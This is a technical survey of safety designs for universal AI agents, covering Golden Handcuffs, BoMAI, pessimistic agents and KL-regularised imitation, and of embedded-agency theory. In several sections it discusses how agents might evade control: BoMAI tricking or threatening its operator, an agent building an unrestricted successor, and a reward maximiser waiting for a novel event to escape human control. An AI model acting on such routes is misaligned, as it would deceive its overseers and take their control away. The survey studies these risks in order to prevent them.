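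The chance of starting an exploration falls to 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. With a discount factor of 0.9, exploring mentors act on average for at most 35% of the first million steps and about 5% of the first billion.

### How well it performs

Ebtekar and Cohen's capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. At each step, the agent's shortfall is the value of following that mentor from then on minus the value of the agent's own policy, or zero if the agent does better than every mentor. The theorem bounds the expected sum of the squared shortfalls over $T$ steps by terms that grow no faster than $T^{2/3}\log T$. The average shortfall therefore goes to zero, and the agent's regret, the total of its shortfalls, grows more slowly than $T$. The theorem assumes that the true environment has a positive weight $w$ and never gives a negative reward.

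Like asymptotic optimality, this standard counts no further loss once the agent is in a trap, so something else must protect the agent from traps. The bound is also very loose when $L$ is large, because one of its terms contains $L^2$. With $L$ at about a million, a single mentor and $w = 2^{-20}$, the bound exceeds the largest possible total until the agent has run for more than $10^{41}$ steps. The agent may do much better than the bound, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

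Safety handovers are limited too. The expected number of steps at which the value is −1 or lower is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = 2^{-20}$, this is about 139,000 steps, even if the agent runs forever.

The reason is similar to the one behind the error bound for Solomonoff's predictor. The value can fall to −1 only if the agent gives negative rewards a discounted probability of at least $1/L$. Whenever such a reward does not arrive, the environments that predicted it lose weight. Over the agent's life, the probabilities it assigns to a negative reward at the next step add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$ on average, so it cannot keep giving negative rewards such a high probability for long.

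### Stopping complexity

The safety theorem depends on how easily one can single out a moment in the agent's history. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, compare this to telling a driver which exit to take on a long road. "Take exit number $N$" requires about $\log_2 N$ bits. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays the same length however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because a driver passing that exit cannot know it is the last one.

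The stopping complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at its end. Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced the idea in *Universal probability-free prediction* (2016). The moment a certain door first opens has low stopping complexity, even if it comes after a billion steps. An uneventful step in the middle of a long routine usually has high stopping complexity, because a program has to identify it by its step number. Moments with low complexity are rare. As Andreev and colleagues explain, fewer than $2^n$ moments in any one history can have a stopping complexity below $n$, so fewer than 1,024 have a complexity below 10 bits.

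Ebtekar and Cohen use such moments to build frightening hypotheses. They take any environment that fits the agent's experience and a short program that halts for the first time now, and combine them into a new environment. It behaves like the original until the program halts, then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. The two environments have made identical predictions so far, so past evidence cannot favour either. The new one has less weight only because its description is longer, by the length of the halting program plus a fixed number of bits for the combination.

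The agent must therefore give permanent disaster a probability $p$ of at least about $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of extra bits. Since its value is at most 1 if the disaster does not happen, a mentor takes over if

$$(1-p) - Lp \le -1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p \ge \frac{2}{L+1}.$$

The same calculation applies to a history ending with an action the agent is considering. An action that makes a simple event happen for the first time has a value of −1 or lower, and the optimiser acts only when it has a better option.

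For an event $E$ that a program can recognise from the history, let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that does so. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant $C$, the same for every event, such that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the optimiser never makes $E$ happen until a mentor has done so. If $K(E) + C = 20$, then $L$ must be at least $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, and each further bit doubles it. A larger $L$ extends the protection beyond the first occurrence. With $L = 2^{30}$ and the same event, the optimiser cannot cause any of the first 37 occurrences.

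The designers do not have to describe $E$, because one choice of $L$ covers every event up to a certain complexity, including catastrophes that nobody has foreseen. If the mentors are short programs, one such event is "the agent does something that no mentor would ever do", so a large enough $L$ rules that out too. If something outside the agent's control makes a simple event happen for the first time, a mentor takes over immediately and can take precautions, such as shutting the agent down.

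### Limits of the guarantee

The agent is uncomputable because it uses a universal mixture. Some research suggests that neural networks share the mixture's bias toward simplicity. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore hope that such networks could approximate the agent, but have not tested this.

The required $L$ may also be impractically large. A program that recognises a real catastrophe from a stream of camera images could easily be a thousand bits long, which would require $L$ to exceed $10^{300}$. The bounds on regret and safety handovers grow with $L$, so they would be too loose to be useful in practice. Ebtekar and Cohen expect that only experiments can show whether some value of $L$ gives both acceptable safety and acceptable performance.

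The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad. If no mentor could cure a certain disease, and a short program can recognise a cure, an agent with a large $L$ will not cure it either. Just as Solomonoff's mixture gives a relatively high probability to a surprise on day $2^{20}$, a Golden Handcuffs agent with a large $L$ may hand over control at round-numbered steps even when nothing has happened. More adventurous mentors would let the agent do more, but somebody would have to verify that those mentors are safe.

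The safety theorem's protection depends on how the mentors behave. Once a mentor has unplugged a camera to clean it, the optimiser may eventually unplug one too. Mentors also have to act in situations the optimiser has created, and may make mistakes there that they have never made before, just as a driver who has never crashed may crash if she has to take the wheel at 200 kilometres an hour.

The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. If a short program can recognise when the agent is building a successor, the safety theorem rules this out at first, but the protection weakens once a mentor has written any program that fits the same description.

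### BoMAI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* takes a different approach with BoMAI, the agent that shares a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI's safety depends on when it receives its rewards. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types in an observation and a reward. BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. BoMAI can influence the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, when the episode's rewards are already settled, so power over the outside world could not raise them.

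But BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and ordinary experience cannot rule out a signal model, in which its reward is whatever a certain memory cell contains. If BoMAI believed this model, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside that eventually alters the cell.

The design therefore penalises models that need a lot of memory during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's starting weight by some $\beta$ below 1. With $\beta = \tfrac12$, 100 extra cells divide the starting weight by $2^{100}$. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that leaves it frozen until the door opens.

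If dangerous models always need more memory than the true one, BoMAI eventually stops using them, with a probability that approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. The evidence for this assumption is indirect. Among successful programs on a public set of reinforcement learning tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

A human mentor, separate from the operator, explores by acting for whole episodes. The probability that the mentor acts in an episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1. The squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the mentor's episodes become rare, and BoMAI's reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

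The safety result applies only in the long run. The informal argument for safety before then is that BoMAI should learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. It could even threaten the operator with harm outside the room, but the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving.

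### Pessimism over world models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that needs no sealed room. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds some fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among these models. (The Choquet integral also assumes the worst, but only about missing probability.)

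Suppose the agent considers three models. A familiar action is worth 0.5 in all of them.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Value of a new action | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

An agent that averages over the models values the new action at 0.87 and takes it. With $\beta = 0.85$, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models, so the new action is worth 0.9 at worst and the agent takes it too. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent also has to include the third model, where the new action is worth 0, so it prefers the familiar action.

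Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also needs a mentor. At each step, the agent picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve under them. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter prove no bound on how long this takes, whereas the Golden Handcuffs theorem gives an explicit rate.

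The safety theorem again uses a world that changes after a new event. Let $\mu_E$ be identical to the true environment until $E$ happens, after which every reward is 0. As long as $\mu_E$ is among the models the agent considers, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or defers. If $w_E$ is the starting weight of $\mu_E$, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

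$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

For $w_E = 2^{-40}$ and a risk of at most 1%, the agent's models must cover all but about one part in $10^{14}$ of its belief. The real world probably has a description much longer than 40 bits, which would require even more pessimism. Letting the mentor act for a long time at the start helps, because the true environment gains weight as it does. The Golden Handcuffs agent improves on this because its safety condition holds with certainty, whatever the weight of the true environment.

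Cohen and Hutter found that even a very pessimistic agent can be distinguished from its mentor. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives ½. For every $\beta$, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. Someone watching the choices will therefore eventually become 99% certain that the coin is biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

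This "certainty" is itself a simple event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost never cause it itself. Both results can hold only if one of the mentor's tosses usually completes the evidence. The agent's earlier choices bring the event within reach, and the mentor then causes it by doing what it always does. So a mentor that would be safe on its own may not be safe as part of such an agent.

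### Staying close to a human policy

Developers of language models often limit reinforcement learning in a simpler way. They start from a base policy that predicts human text and penalise the trained model by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from that policy. If the base policy takes an action with probability 1/1,024 and the trained model always takes it, the penalty is 10 bits. If the base policy never takes the action, the penalty is infinite.

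Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that penalising an agent for departing from a base policy offers little protection if that policy is a Bayesian imitator that has learned from the actions of trusted people. For any simple event that did not occur during training, each model of these people has a slightly longer variant in which they behave the same way until the event and then maximise reward. Both models fit the training data equally well, so the imitator has to give such behaviour some probability. An agent can wait for the event, incur a one-time penalty of about as many bits as it takes to describe the switch, and maximise reward from then on with almost no further penalty.

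Ebtekar and Cohen's proof uses the same kind of construction, but the possibility that everything changes after a new event makes their agent cautious. Here that possibility justifies a reward maximiser's actions, because people *might* have acted the same way.

More training data helps very little. The people will have encountered more kinds of event, so the simplest event they have not encountered will be more complex. But this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

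In an experiment with the language model Mixtral, Cohen and colleagues also trained a simulated teacher to get cheerful replies from a simulated student. They limited the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral's own behaviour to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence.

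With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent after a student says "I didn't want to bother you". Another language model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher above the one with a 20-nat budget 89% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that an agent with a small budget can turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would not show. The models were too weak to test whether an agent would use a new event to escape human control.

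*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a more cautious imitator as a remedy. The imitator considers several probable models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. Suppose one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives each 0.5. The imitator then chooses A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the person.

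If the true model of the person is among those considered, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is then at least as close to the person and can never do anything the person would never do. By considering more models, the designers can make the chance that the true model ever drops out of the set as small as they like.

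In a small test, an imitator of this kind learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it asked for help about 490 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. But the imitator had only about half a million models of the person to consider, and no one yet knows how to build a practical version for language models. An agent that must stay close to such an imitator may also find no acceptable action and have to ask for help.

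| Design | Guarantee about reward | Guarantee about safety |
|---|---|---|
| BoMAI | At least the mentor's in the long run | Probably loses any reason to influence the outside world eventually, if the memory assumption holds |
| Pessimism over world models | At least the mentor's in the long run | Probably never the first to cause a given event that is quick to check |
| Staying close to a cautious imitator | None | Probably stays as close to the person's policy as to the imitator's |
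| Golden Handcuffs | Average shortfall against the best mentor goes to zero, at a known rate | Optimiser is never the first to cause an event that is simple enough for the chosen $L$ |

### How often an agent has to ask

All these designs are meant to let people help less often as the agent learns. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this is possible. In its model, each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. A 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps.

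Regret that grows more slowly than time is therefore not a strong enough guarantee when catastrophes are possible. If the added risks of disaster at each step summed to 1,000 over a million steps, the average would be only 0.1% per step, but the agent would almost certainly not survive. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the appropriate goal as subconstant regret, which means that total regret goes to zero as the planned lifetime grows.

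Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking for help at a constant rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, both the regret and the rate of asking can approach zero. The designs above also depend on assumptions about what the agent can learn. The Golden Handcuffs agent must give the true environment a positive weight from the start, and the cautious imitator must do the same for the person's policy.

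## Agents that are part of the world they model

Most guarantees about universal agents require the true environment to have positive weight in the agent's belief. These guarantees don't apply to AIXI if its environment contains the computer that runs it, because no hypothesis in its mixture can describe AIXI exactly.

No environment in the mixture can display AIXI's next action on a screen one step in advance, with certainty. Suppose one could. A program can approximate that environment's probabilities from below, so it could run the approximation until one action's probability rose above one half. That action would have to be AIXI's choice, so the program would compute AIXI's policy, which Leike and Hutter proved impossible.

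Another obstacle is that AIXI plans as if it will pick the best available action at every future step, whatever happens in the meantime. In all of its hypotheses, the environment can change what AIXI perceives but not how it chooses.

### The anvil problem

Fox's *Anvil Problem* reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 prediction that AIXI and AIXI*tl* would eventually drop an anvil on themselves out of curiosity. Yudkowsky reasoned that neither agent can conceive of an outside event changing its own computations.

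Nobody has proved this prediction. AIXI's mixture contains environments where the percepts stop, or every later reward is 0, once an anvil falls on the robot. If these have enough weight, AIXI avoids the anvil as it would anything else with bad consequences. AIXI also tries an untested action only when it expects more reward from doing so. But a robot whose computer has never been damaged has little evidence about how an anvil would affect its rewards. It also can't infer this from the fact that the computer produces its choices, because no hypothesis includes that fact.

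The failure is clearer when the damage leaves the agent running. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) considers a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 per step in the corridor. In a contaminated room it earns 1 per step if it acts properly and 0 if it does not, and the radiation makes it act wrongly 80% of the time. AIXI can learn exactly what each action in the room leads to. But it plans its actions instead of predicting them, so it expects to act properly next time and earn 1. It keeps going back into the room, where it earns 0.2 per step on average.

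Wyeth and Hutter address this with a "hardened" AIXI that recalculates at every step which actions it would have chosen in the past. It treats those choices as its actions and the radiation's effect on them as part of the environment. The robot can then learn that choosing to clean in this room usually results in something other than cleaning, so it stays in the corridor.

A more direct idea is to connect AIXI*tl*'s output to its own source code, so that it can at least modify itself. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* points out that the result would no longer be AIXI*tl*. A commenter adds that the agent's first rewrite would very probably produce something useless, because the agent starts without a good model of self-modification.

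### Embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no clear input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and can think about and alter herself. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but nobody has a comparable theory of agents like Emmy.

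Demski and Garrabrant divide the missing theory into four overlapping problems:

- **Decision theory:** what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the environment.
- **Embedded world-models:** how to model a world that is larger than the agent and contains it.
- **Robust delegation:** how to build a more intelligent successor, or become one, without losing the original goals.
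- **Subsystem alignment:** how to avoid creating parts that work against the whole.

The five-and-ten problem shows that even a trivial choice can become hard. An agent that knows its own source code can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that one action pays more than the other. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and if the search fails, it takes the $10.

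If the agent proved the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0", it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the statement is provable. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

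Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 cannot calculate what to expect if it takes the $10, because it would have to divide by a probability of zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result may still not be sensible. Suppose an agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then keep turning left because it expects turning right to go badly, as many things do for a damaged agent. This is a bad reason to turn left, because turning right would not cause the damage.

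### Joint AIXI

The most obvious way to make AIXI part of its world is to let it predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study this agent, called joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In a note announcing the paper, Wyeth says he had looked for a solid proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent and found none.

Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's mixture $\xi_U$ to the whole history, as if one program had produced both the actions and the percepts. To evaluate an action, it uses the conditional probability

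$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \frac{\xi_U(h_{<t} a_t e_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t} a_t)}.$$

The agent's actions come from maximising reward, not from any program in the mixture, so the usual convergence theorem does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter examine the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in about the simplest environment possible. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its percept is a reward equal to the number it chose. A person would notice the pattern almost immediately. But Wyeth and Hutter adapt a 2011 theorem about sequences to show that, for some series of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns it. The probability it gives to the correct percept falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount at infinitely many steps.

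If that amount were 10%, then after a hundred such steps the probability of the whole percept series would be below $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, and it would approach zero as the steps continued. For standard AIXI, this probability never falls below the starting weight of the copying environment. AIXI does not predict its own actions, so even strange ones cannot count as evidence against the correct environment.

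In joint AIXI, every hypothesis must also account for the actions. The hypothesis "the actions are coin tosses, and each percept copies the last action" loses half its weight with every action. It competes with programs that print the agent's history up to its latest action and then stop. The next percept rules out any such program, but the adversary can choose actions so that new ones repeatedly gain a substantial share of the weight. Joint AIXI therefore repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to receiving no percept at all, rather than coming to expect the wrong one. A reward-maximising agent treats receiving no percept as its own death.

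Solomonoff's normalisation corrects for this missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter show that a normalised joint AIXI eventually predicts every deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions the adversary picks, as long as the percepts keep arriving. They doubt that this result extends to environments with randomness, but the question remains open. Unlike the theorem for standard AIXI, theirs doesn't limit the total error.

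It is unclear whether the unnormalised agent would ever fail in practice. The harmful series of actions must be uncomputable, but joint AIXI's choices may be uncomputable too, so computability does not rule out the series. Joint AIXI chooses actions for their expected reward, not to confuse its own predictor, so it may never produce a harmful series.

### The agent's own action as evidence

Because joint AIXI gives its actions a probability, each action it considers changes the weights of its hypotheses. Suppose it has two hypotheses with equal weight. In one, it presses the left button 90% of the time and every reward is 1. In the other, it presses left 10% of the time and every reward is 0. Pressing left makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, and pressing right reverses them. It therefore expects a reward of 0.9 from the left button and 0.1 from the right, even though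 neither button affects the reward. Standard AIXI would expect 0.5 from both.

Joint AIXI thus follows a form of evidential decision theory, under which the best action is the one that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Evidential reasoning looks foolish in this example but better when an agent faces a copy of itself.

Joint AIXI never divides by zero, because its mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. Its expectations about unlikely actions can still be unreasonable, as the cosmic ray example shows.

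Wyeth and Hutter also mention a compromise, which is to turn each joint hypothesis into an environment by keeping only its probabilities for percepts, and then mix these environments. Actions no longer change the weights, and the mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI gives it. The mixture therefore learns the copying environment whatever the agent does. It also keeps some evidential reasoning, because joint AIXI's whole mixture is one of its hypotheses.

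### Reflective oracles

Another approach is to enlarge the set of hypotheses until it contains the agent. An ordinary halting oracle is not enough, because it determines halting only for programs that do not use it. An agent that used the oracle would again be more powerful than anything it could reason about.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that use the same oracle. Given a machine $T$, an input $x$, a possible output $\alpha$ and a number $p$, the oracle answers yes if $T$ outputs $\alpha$ on $x$ with a probability greater than $p$, and no if the probability is smaller. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

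The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will output A with probability above one half, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the machine would never output A if the oracle always answered yes and would always output A if it always answered no. If the oracle instead tosses a fair coin, the machine outputs A with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

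A machine may also run forever without an output. The oracle then answers as if the missing probability belonged to the possible outputs, so that their probabilities sum to 1. A machine can find any of these probabilities to any desired precision by halving the range of possible values with each question. Ten questions narrow the range to a width of less than 0.001.

Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used such an oracle to build a reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a machine with the oracle can generate. To choose between two actions, the agent queries the oracle about which has the higher value, and if the values are equal, the choice may be random. The agent is therefore itself a machine with the oracle, so it can give positive weight to an environment that contains it.

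Random tie-breaking also makes the agent easier to approximate. Ties are one reason nobody has shown that standard AIXI's exactly optimal policy is limit computable. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program can approximate reflective AIXI ever more closely.

However, many reflective oracles exist. If a machine never halts and never consults the oracle, different oracles can assign it any output. Agents can reason about one another in this way only if they all use the same oracle, and the theory does not determine which one.

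### The grain of truth condition

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer stated the grain of truth condition for players who learn about one another during a long game. Each player has beliefs about the others' strategies and plays the best response to those beliefs. For the players to learn what the others will do, their beliefs must not rule out the strategies the others actually follow.

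It is difficult for an agent to model others of its own kind because the best response to a set of strategies often lies outside the set. For instance, an agent that considers every computable opponent may need an uncomputable strategy to respond optimally. If its opponent is the same kind of agent, neither has a hypothesis that describes the other.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example where the condition holds. Two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the set they consider is to cooperate until some fixed step and defect from then on, or to start defecting earlier if the other player does. If a player is nearly sure that the other will start defecting at step 10, the best response may be to start at step 9. That response is also in the set,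 so the players' beliefs can be consistent. But the set is tiny, and the players have to know the game.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to construct a much larger set of strategies. It contains every computable strategy and Bayes-optimal strategies for beliefs over the set itself. They also prove two convergence results.

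Bayesian players who know the game and repeat it forever come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. This is surprising for games like matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player can lose every round, so both players have to randomise in equilibrium, but Bayesian reasoning doesn't require them to.

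Thompson sampling still works if the players do not know the game. Wyeth and colleagues prove that every computable game has limit-computable strategies of this kind. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that a player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to the others approaches 1 over time. Kim and Lee show that a group of AIQI agents also approaches an equilibrium. As with asymptotic optimality for a single agent, the comparison starts from the player's present position, so it does not guarantee that the player avoids traps.

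An equilibrium is also not necessarily a good outcome. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, propose an agent that replaces planning with predictions of its own behaviour. Besides the mixture $\xi$ over environments, Self-AIXI has a mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which it updates on its own past actions. It chooses

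$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}, a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ is the value it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI optimises only the present step, and as $\zeta$ learns from the improved actions, its predictions of its own behaviour improve too.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected value approaches AIXI's under two main assumptions. Self-AIXI's own policy must be among the policies it considers, and its behaviour must be "sensible off-policy", a technical condition on its value after actions it would not normally take. They also compared computable versions of the two agents, and the self-predicting version did better in three environments and equally well in two.

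Wyeth objects that the proof gives no example of a suitable set of policies, though reflective oracles can supply one. A more serious problem is that the "sensible off-policy" condition practically assumes the conclusion. In an example suggested to him, an agent stands on an island and can swim well enough to reach a better one. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump in and swim. An agent that predicts its own behaviour might see only a 40% chance that it will swim once it is in the water. Jumping is then worth 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

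The same doubt can be useful to the robot at the disaster site, which should not trust itself to act properly under radiation. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn this from experience. Wyeth sees an unavoidable trade-off between trusting one's future choices and recognising that something may interfere with them.

Kim and Lee remove the disputed condition by giving the agent a small, constant chance of acting randomly at every step. They prove that this agent becomes nearly optimal in the long run if its own policy is among those it considers. The islander eventually jumps in and learns what it does next. But constant exploration also leads the agent into any trap within reach.

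Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent at the start, so it learns nothing about the environment from its own actions. Wyeth combines self-prediction with joint AIXI's single mixture and a reflective oracle, and calls the result self-reflective AIXI. With the oracle, the single mixture and the pair of separate mixtures give every history the same probability up to a constant factor, so either agent can unlearn its initial assumption. Wyeth also tried to prove that the new agent is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing as it does now, but found a gap in the argument and doubts the theorem is true as stated.

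### When similar agents meet

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar agent for worlds with other learning agents. Each of the agent's hypotheses, called a "universe", describes the agent and its environment together. The paper also uses reflective oracles, so the true universe can be among the hypotheses even if it contains several agents of this kind. Each agent can then predict the others correctly, including what they predict about it.

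An agent that favors simple universes expects to meet others like itself. Suppose the agent's program is 1,000 bits long. Describing a universe that also contains an unrelated agent of the same length takes about 2,000 bits for the two programs, but if the second agent is a copy, it takes little more than 1,000, because the description can use the same program twice. If the instruction to copy takes 20 bits, the universe with the copy gets about $2^{980}$ times as much prior weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

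This can change what the agent does in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players earn 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the cooperator earns 0. If the agent believes that, whichever choice it makes, the other player will make the same one with probability $q$, then cooperating is worth $0.6q$ and defecting is worth $0.2q + (1-q) = 1 - 0.8q$. The agent cooperates if $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. Causal decision theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's.

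If the true universe is among their hypotheses, these agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. This makes cooperation possible but not certain. An agent that always defects gets little evidence about what similar agents would do if it cooperated, so it may keep mistaken beliefs about them.

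Meulemans and colleagues see a parallel with AI systems built on foundation models, which also use a single model to predict both actions and percepts. But their convergence theorem applies to ideal Bayesian agents and does not show that current systems would cooperate with their copies.

### Space-time embedding

Orseau and Ring went furthest in removing the boundary between agent and world. In 2011 they put their survival agent's code inside the environment, but a computer outside the environment still ran the code. Their *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* of 2012 describes several degrees of embedding. In the most extreme, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. It has no protected memory or separate input channel, and the universe's rules determine everything that happens to it.

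This measure of intelligence covers anvils, radiation and self-modification without special treatment. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Demski and Garrabrant object that it evaluates an agent from the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer who stands outside the universe and selects the agent to place in it. An embedded agent cannot take that viewpoint when deciding how to think.

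| Approach | Main assumption | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised joint AIXI | The environment is deterministic | Learns to predict its percepts, whatever its actions |
| Reflective AIXI | Agent and environment use the same reflective oracle | Can give positive weight to environments that contain it |
| Self-AIXI | Its policy is among those it considers, and it is "sensible off-policy" or keeps exploring | Value approaches AIXI's, or becomes nearly optimal with exploration |
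| Thompson sampling with a grain of truth | All players use the same reflective oracle, and the game is computable | Players approach best responses to one another |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | The true universe is among the agent's hypotheses | Agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium |
| Space-time embedding | The agent is part of the universe's computation | A definition of value and intelligence for such agents |

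### What unlimited computation hides

Reflective oracles give agents and environments the same computing power, but it is more than any physical computer can have. Any agent in a universe with limited computing power must have limited computing power too. Wyeth warns that a theory of embedded agents with unlimited computing power could therefore turn out to describe nothing. One could study what happens as computing power grows without bound, but the result may depend on how fast the agent's power grows compared with its environment's.

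An agent with unlimited computation has no use for a calculator or a notepad, so the theory cannot explain why a real agent would want them. It also has no reason to consider the time or energy its thinking uses. Soares describes a box containing ten prizes. An agent can easily take one, or take all ten by solving a very hard computational problem, but the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent's computer. Soares argues that AIXI could never understand that thinking harder would heat its hardware. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations would learn this from experience. He accepts, though, that AIXI's theory cannot directly address how an agent should use limited computing power.

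Limited agents also face logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what they already know. Emmy might know the true laws of physics and still be unable to work out what they predict for tomorrow. Bayes' rule requires each hypothesis to assign a probability to each observation, so she could not use it to test those laws against what happens tomorrow. Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and updating them after each new proof does not solve this, because the probabilities can keep swinging back and forth. Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction, which Garrabrant and others developed, as an early attempt at a theory that includes mathematical uncertainty.

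Self-improvement is another gap. An embedded agent may want to build a successor that thinks better than it does, and it would have to trust that successor without being able to predict its actions. Reflective AIXI can reason about other agents as powerful as itself, but Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how it would treat repeated self-improvement, because an agent with unlimited computation already thinks as well as its definition allows.
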